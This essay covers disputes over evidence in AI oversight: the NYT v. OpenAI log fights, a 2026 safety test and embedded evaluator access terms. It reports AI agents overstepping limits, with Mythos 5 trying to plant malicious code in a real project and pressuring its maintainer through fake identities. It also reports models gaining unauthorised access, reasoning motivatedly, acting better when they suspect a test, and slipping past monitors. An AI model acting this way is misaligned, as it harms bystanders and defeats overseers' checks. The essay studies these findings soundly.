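In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. One exhibit contained 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from Times articles almost word for word. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI replied that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the results were highly anomalous, had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and came from prompts that quoted the articles and broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times answered that it had used the product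 only to look for evidence of copying. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT's Copyright Case* (2024) sided with OpenAI.

The two sides mostly agreed that the model could produce such text. A passage that matches a published article for several hundred words is hard to explain by luck, and even a model prompted with a long quotation must get the rest from somewhere. OpenAI's objection matters much more to how often the model produces such text. A hundred examples would suggest that ordinary users often get whole articles from ChatGPT if they came from 200 attempts, but not if they came from 50,000.

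A complete record of the Times's prompts would answer this, but litigants may not have to hand one over. In a separate case that authors brought against OpenAI, a federal judge in California ruled in August 2024 that prompts written by the authors' lawyers were protected legal work. The authors had to disclose the prompts behind their complaint but not the ones that had failed, so the total number of attempts stayed hidden. OpenAI should be able to count the requests from any account it can identify, but outsiders would have to trust its count.

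The news organisations wanted OpenAI's records of other users' chats, partly to show that copying also happened when no one was trying to provoke it. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 after the parties reached an agreement.

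A second dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to produce. The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the entire sample, and in December refused to reconsider. Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026.

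A sample that size can detect rare events. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, the 20 million would contain about 20 of them on average. If a thorough search found none, the rate in the pool would almost certainly be below

$$\frac{3}{20{,}000{,}000}=0.15\text{ per million},$$

with 95% confidence. OpenAI's proposed search could have left out conversations that its search terms failed to catch, and the other side would have had no way to notice.

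The calculation applies only to the pool from which the sample came. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, and people who use a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall may delete more chats than most users. The May 2025 order couldn't recover chats already erased.

According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the news organisations have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. These accusations come from OpenAI's opponents in the case. A tamper-evident trail that recorded deletions could show what OpenAI erased and when, but not whether it meant to hide anything.

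*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial. The main legal issue is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal government has sided with OpenAI. Logs can help a judge estimate how often ChatGPT competes with a newspaper by reproducing its articles, but they don't show whether training on those articles was lawful.

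### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic agreed on much more than the parties to the other disputes did. In late July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In its August *Incident Report*, the institute counted 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

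Neither lab denied it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed its model's two actions and pointed out that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the misconduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, which fits the institute's count. Anthropic also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

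A lab could have disputed the finding by pointing to the test conditions. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the labs' filters against cyberattacks, so the public never had access to the models in this form. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which made the task look impossible within the rules. But the institute disclosed all of this in August. It added that the agent had misbehaved in some runs even with correct instructions, which weakens the argument that the faulty instructions were to blame.

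The institute ran the evaluation and was partly at fault, since its own choices had exposed strangers to the agents. It therefore had a reason to blame the model, while Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. The two shared their evidence under terms that let a few researchers at each read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. The public has only short excerpts, so most readers have to trust the two organisations or wait for METR.

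Both published an analysis on 23 October of a failure of *alignment*. AISI (2026) describes an aligned model as one that reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The question was whether this was an honest mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute by recreating the moment before the worst action. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. For each edited summary, they let the model continue the task with all its actions simulated, and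 separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the rules. Yet in all 25 runs with the full 16 clarifications, it went on attacking when it resumed the task, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap between answers and actions. For some of them, the gap almost disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

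The researchers also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Mythos 5 used these bad arguments more often than any other model they compared. They found no clearly bad arguments for the view that the maintainer was real.

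This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiment with the clarifications. The researchers drew up the list after reading the models' answers, so the finding is exploratory. The maintainer was in fact human, which makes a poor argument for that conclusion easier to overlook. Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models being compared, sorted the answers. The researchers also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and that they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm a cause.

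### Why the newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 other simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
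| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that Anthropic's newer ones did far better, but they differ over the reason. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute says it can't separate that explanation from another, that the newer models more often recognise when their alignment is being tested and behave accordingly.

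Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it far more often. If the newer models hold back because they suspect a test, the table is weak evidence of what they would do on a real job. A sceptic could compare the runs in which a newer model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't, but a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

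The zeros in the table don't mean the same thing either. Opus 5.5 mostly gave harm or the limits of the task as its reason for stopping. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which they were. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in a case involving real people.

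Both sides have the transcripts. They disagree about what to infer from them, not about whether entries are missing or files were altered. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by giving outsiders its training records, or versions of a model from before and after a specific training change, so that they could test the effect of that change directly. Even then, the change might have affected the model's ability to recognize a test as well as its behavior.

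A related investigation did turn out to be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

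An index of every test that had internet access, written when each test ran, would have made the gap easier to find in July. But an incident could still have gone unnoticed even if its transcript was authentic, unaltered and correctly filed. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have missed one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

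### Risks without an agreed measure

Each side in the COMPAS dispute had a measure it could calculate, but for some AI risks nobody has one. Cotra argued in September 2026 that this is true of *loss of control*, the danger that AI systems will undermine or escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to do this, and companies' claims about it are "too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly.

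Cotra therefore thinks that much of the talk about outside verification is premature. An auditor can check whether a lab ran a test it promised to run, but can't check whether a model is "safe from loss of control" until people agree on what result would count against that claim. Until then, Cotra wants investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

Publication would help competing labs learn from one another's safety work. They find it legally and socially awkward to exchange details in private, so they rely mainly on public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than the labs' employees do, could join the argument over standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was tough or friendly, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

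Cotra doesn't ask governments and companies to wait for a mature science before making decisions, which a critic could say they can't do. Cotra also wants labs to keep slowing down on their own where safety requires it. A stronger objection is that much of the best evidence is confidential or dangerous to publish. Cotra concedes that evaluators will have to withhold some of it, and that outside scientists will generally have to trust them not to lie outright. A log of commitments could at least expose later changes to the withheld material, but it wouldn't supply the missing measure.

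### What better records would have changed

No set of records would have fully settled any of the five disputes. Better records could have settled part of every dispute except the one over COMPAS, or narrowed it.

| Dispute | Main question at issue | Record that would have helped | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Inference | None of importance; both sides had the data | Left alone |
| Rekognition | Origin, then inference | Version and settings for every test, old versions kept available, and the thresholds police used | Narrowed to whether the test resembled police use |
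| X Corp. v. Media Matters | Completeness, then inference | The full browsing session, and X's counts for a random sample of extremist posts | Narrowed; frequency settled, the advertisers' motives left alone |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Completeness | Every prompt behind the 100 examples, including failures, and a record of deleted logs | Manipulation claim largely settled; fair use left alone |
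| Mythos 5 | Inference | Training records and earlier versions of the newer models | The facts were already agreed; the cause of the improvement perhaps narrowed |

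## Disputes over access and the right to publish

Anthropic's training records might have narrowed the argument over why its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but outsiders can read those records only if Anthropic lets them. Before anyone has a finding to log, labs and evaluators now often argue about which systems the evaluator may examine, whom it may talk to, and what the lab may cut from the report.

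Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough, including that a model can do serious damage while the lab is still using it internally, and that many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, therefore argues for *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside the lab with agreed access. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds up well because evaluators who can only chat with a model can't find out whether the lab's monitor was running at a given time.

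Access is hard to negotiate because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the "mutual privacy problem". The evaluator with the 400 prompts, for example, wants the lab's filter settings but doesn't want the lab to see the prompts. The problem is worse when an evaluator works inside the lab, because searching the lab's files on the lab's computers may reveal what the evaluator suspects.

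### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI then published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one of them gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. Software companies often ask for such a delay because criminals can exploit an unfixed flaw. That reason is much weaker when the finding is that a lab ran its tests badly.

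Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

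Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its arrangements. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

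The sources are anonymous, and they described a negotiation that was still in progress. But neither company denied in its reply that it wanted some control, and Anthropic's right to approve new firms is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said.

The fear about trade secrets is reasonable. Someone who has spent four months reading a lab's training records knows things that a competitor would pay for, and will still know them after the work ends. But the proposed remedies also have drawbacks. An employee will say less to an evaluator while a colleague from the lab sits beside them. A ban on working at two labs at once would leave each lab with fewer qualified evaluators, from a group that is already small, and make it harder for one team to compare two labs by the same standard. As another of Reuters' sources pointed out, what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what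 an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the makeup of the training data may be both a trade secret and the reason a model learned to deceive.

### OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

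Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have each described their terms in public. Apollo's terms come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's come from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
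| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls? | Do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? |
| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Unreleased models | Some included | At least one included, but no published results about it |
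| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Employees' statements | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes the point independently | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Right to report limits | Can explain redactions and declined attestations, and how they affect its conclusions | Will list what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and the effect |

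Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and desks. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, to evaluate it, and has said that evaluation shouldn't work this way, according to a report that Stan links to. Even without a fee, Transluce depends on OpenAI, which approves each member of Transluce's embedded staff and decides on each further request for access. The two organisations also intend to arrange a larger assessment in early 2027, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

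The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo argues for embedding partly because models that a lab uses before release can be dangerous, and Transluce can't publish its findings about those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. This gives a complete copy to somebody other than the managers, but not to anybody outside OpenAI. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

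The rule about employees affects what Apollo learns from them in conversation. For example, an engineer may mention over lunch that a monitor was down for most of August. Apollo can look for records of the failure or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If there are no records and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not the failure. The rule protects the lab from half-understood gossip, but it also lets the lab block publication of anything that people know but nobody wrote down.

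Those people are also hard to reach. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

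Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information and say that they worked within their jobs and the norms of the time. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors much narrower access. An outsider can't tell from the letter alone whether they broke the company's rules, but an employee who has followed the case may well decide not to talk to an evaluator either way.

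### A standard list of conditions

Transluce says its final report will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It mainly helps readers compare the conditions evaluators worked under. If one evaluator reports "deep access" and another "privileged access", readers can't tell which saw more unless both answer the same questions about what they could examine and who could change the report. Shared questions also make a missing answer easy to notice.

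The standard does not bind a lab that declines to meet it. If the lab falls short of a condition, an evaluator can still comply fully by reporting this, and the assessment may go ahead.

Brundage and colleagues instead propose grading how much confidence an audit can justify, which is different from whether the lab passed. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to hold up even if the lab is trying to deceive the auditor. A six-week pilot in which the lab chooses the documents and rules on each request seems to belong near the bottom of that scale, even though Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes that a model writes while working towards an answer. Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. A low level needn't count against the pilot, as long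 as nobody later cites the pilot as proof that OpenAI's models are aligned.

### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen also said he was disappointed that Apollo had, in his view, tried to sway OpenAI's decisions during their talks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told Axios that "we have leaned into safety and walked the walk on it".

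Nightingale sided with Apollo, describing the access in its memo as less than the November announcement had promised and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Talks were continuing on 5 December.

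Meinke and Chen may be describing the same offer. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more later, while Meinke's complaint concerns the full scope. OpenAI's published description doesn't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data for a first stage, and "selected" could mean one checkpoint or a thousand.

The four claims that Apollo is supposed to assess are much broader than that:

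1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Most of these say that something never happened, so partial access affects them unevenly. One transcript of a model sabotaging a monitor refutes the third claim, wherever Apollo finds it. To support the claim, Apollo has to look widely. Suppose the lab's models produced 10 million transcripts during internal use, and the evaluator read a random 10,000 without finding an attempt. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about

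$$\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%,$$

which still leaves room for 3,000 attempts. If the lab picked the 10,000 transcripts, the calculation doesn't apply at all, and a clean result says very little about the rest.

A narrow scope therefore tends to help the lab. It makes a damaging discovery less likely, and a headline such as "Evaluators find no evidence of subversion" reads the same whether they searched everything or only a small part. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources. So far, the public has been protected by Apollo's right to describe its own limits, which it calls "meta-transparency". Chen's complaint suggests that this right has some effect, since OpenAI evidently minded Apollo talking about its access before the talks had ended.

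Korbak drew a harsher conclusion about the September promise. It was, he wrote, "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### Logging requests, drafts and cuts

Dated records would have made the Apollo dispute easier to follow. The most useful record would be the scope, signed by both sides before the work began and listing the evidence needed to test each claim. They could log its hash and reveal the text if a dispute arose. The hash would show that the text had not changed, but it would not clarify vague wording. If the text said "selected checkpoints", a judge still could not tell which checkpoints were meant.

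The invented lab offers a more detailed test. Suppose that after the quarrel over the 400 prompts it lets the evaluator's staff in for six weeks from 6 July, to check the claim that its self-harm filter was on for all users on 3 March. Their requests might go like this:

| Date | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Filter settings for the first week of March | Approved on 8 July |
| 9 July | Employees' incident reports about the filter | Declined on 16 July as confidential |
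| 13 July | Interview with the engineer who maintains the filter | None by the end of the visit |
| 20 July | Random sample of 10,000 long conversations from 3 March | Approved on 31 July, but the lab chose the conversations |

The case in the third row is easy to lose without a log, because the lab never refused. Delay alone can use up a short visit. A six-week visit has 30 working days, and three requests that each depend on the previous answer and take five days would use up half of them. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so they also run through Christmas and New Year. The agreement should therefore treat a request as declined after a fixed number of days without an answer. The CVE Program's 72-hour limit for suppliers who don't respond works in much the same way.

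The fourth row has the opposite problem. The lab could truthfully say that it had approved the request, so a log that recorded only "approved" or "declined" would omit the most important change. Each entry needs to include the exact request and answer.

The lab should sign each request when it arrives, or it could later deny receiving it. The request's text can stay hidden behind a cryptographic commitment until the report comes out, with only a number, a date and a status made public. This protects the engineer in the third row, whom colleagues could easily identify from the words "maintains the filter", and stops other labs from learning what the evaluator found interesting.

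Evaluators can abuse such a log too. A team that wanted to embarrass the lab could file 200 requests for things it didn't need and announce that the lab had refused 90% of them. To discourage this, evaluators could be required to state which claim each request would help test, and a third party could judge whether it really would. The raw percentage of refusals should carry little weight.

On 10 August the evaluator finishes a draft of the report and, before the lab sees it, logs the next record, a hash of the text combined with a random value. The draft says that the filter missed 18 of the 60 dangerous conversations the evaluator replayed through it. The lab asks the evaluator to remove both numbers because people trying to evade the filter could use them to estimate how often they might succeed. The published report says that the filter "missed some conversations".

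The finding remains, but a reader can no longer tell whether the filter misses 1 of 60 conversations or 59 of them. Apollo's terms allow this kind of cut, since they let OpenAI ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion. A dated log of edits would record that the lab had two numbers removed from one paragraph on 12 August, citing security, and that the evaluator thought the change made the fault look less serious. The two sides might also compromise on a range, such as "between a fifth and a half". This would help an attacker far less than the exact figures, and the public would still learn that the problem was large.

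Some of the edits a lab requests correct real mistakes. If a network error kept one of the 60 conversations from reaching the filter, the lab is right to ask for a correction, and the count becomes 17 or 18 of 59. The log should distinguish corrections of fact from confidentiality cuts and changes of wording. Otherwise, a lab that read the draft carefully and found twelve mistakes would look worse than one that made a single damaging cut.

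The hash is of little use unless somebody holds the full draft. If nobody outside the lab and the evaluator ever sees the draft, the hash proves only that a draft existed. A committee like OpenAI's could check that the version it received is the one the evaluator finished on 10 August, before any pressure from management. The public could use provable redaction to check that the lab's cuts left the surrounding paragraphs intact.

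A hash may be especially useful for results about unreleased models. Suppose an evaluator finds in January that an internal model deceives its testers, and the lab releases that model in April. If the contract then lets the evaluator publish, a hash from January would show that the lab could have known about the deception before the release, provided the lab had received the same file. The lab may resist hashing for this reason, and it may also worry that the hash would authenticate a leaked draft.

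None of these records can make a lab grant access. The lab could decline all four requests on the first morning, and the log would be accurate, complete and tamper-evident even though the evaluator learned nothing about the filter. Hashing the records also doesn't release the evaluator from a duty of confidentiality. An evaluator who has promised not to reveal the 18 of 60 figure would break that promise by revealing it, even with proof that it is correct. A log that starts when the evaluator arrives also omits the stricter evaluators whom the lab never invited.

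### Evaluators without a contract

Most evaluators open an ordinary account without negotiating with the lab, and they accept terms of service that typically forbid users to get around safety measures. Testing whether those measures work can look exactly like trying to get around them. An automated system may close an account that sends 4,000 messages about self-harm, and it has no way to identify the sender as a researcher.

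A ban can damage the finding as well as the evaluator. Suppose the lab closes the account after 900 requests, when the evaluator has sent 90 of the 400 prompts ten times each and seven of them have drawn a dangerous answer. The rate is 7.8%, almost the same as before. If the prompts went out in random order, the 90 are a fair but small sample of the 400, and the same standard calculation that gave a range of 5.5% to 10.8% for the full test now gives about 3.8% to 15.2%. If the evaluator had started with the mildest prompts, the 90 wouldn't represent the rest. The registered plan should therefore fix a random order and include a procedure for stopping early. The evaluator should also save the suspension notice, because the missing 310 prompts will otherwise look like selective reporting.

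Some companies have knowingly cut off critics. In January 2024 the illustrator Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published examples of the image generator Midjourney reproducing characters from well-known films. Midjourney had banned Southen's account after the first results, then banned a new account that Southen bought. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and said that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required it. An official at the commission wrote back that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

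Companies can also sue. In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hateful posts, alleging in part that the group had collected data in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Even if a case is dismissed, eight months of litigation can stop a small group from publishing its next report.

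*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections for people who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. The *legal* safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue them, and the *technical* safe harbour protects them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or giving people with suspended accounts a transparent appeal. A log of findings could help with an appeal. A test plan timestamped before the ban is modest evidence of good faith, although a malicious user could write one too.

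Protection for outside evaluators has come closest to wide adoption through the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter commits companies not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their assessments or publications, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

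This commitment improves on terms that forbid testing, but it appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access under its own published criteria, so it probably doesn't protect a journalist with an ordinary account. Because the chapter concerns large-scale risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, it also might not cover a test of the advice an AI system gives suicidal teenagers.

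Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, offer narrower permission. OpenAI's 2025 call for ways to defeat ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards offered \$25,000 for the first universal method. Applicants needed approval, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the answers and the findings. Secrecy makes sense when a finding could help someone make a bioweapon. If a company applied the same terms to less dangerous flaws, it would be paying evaluators for their silence as well as their reports.

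### What the law gives evaluators

An evaluator who wants more access than a lab will grant has few legal rights to it. The strongest power to compel access belongs to a regulator. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, and appoint independent experts to do the work. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides when to use this power, and evaluators can't apply for access themselves.

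Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks those services pose to the public. It wouldn't cover a chatbot's weights or training records just because the chatbot is popular.

American law does less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to give evaluators access. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but probably not embedded evaluators, who work for someone else. In October 2024, federal copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. They concluded that the researchers' main obstacles were the companies' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption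 couldn't remove.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does limit confidentiality duties. A person can't be held liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An embedded evaluator who found evidence of a crime could use this protection. It wouldn't help an evaluator who found that a filter missed 18 of 60 dangerous conversations, unless that broke some law, and it doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers.
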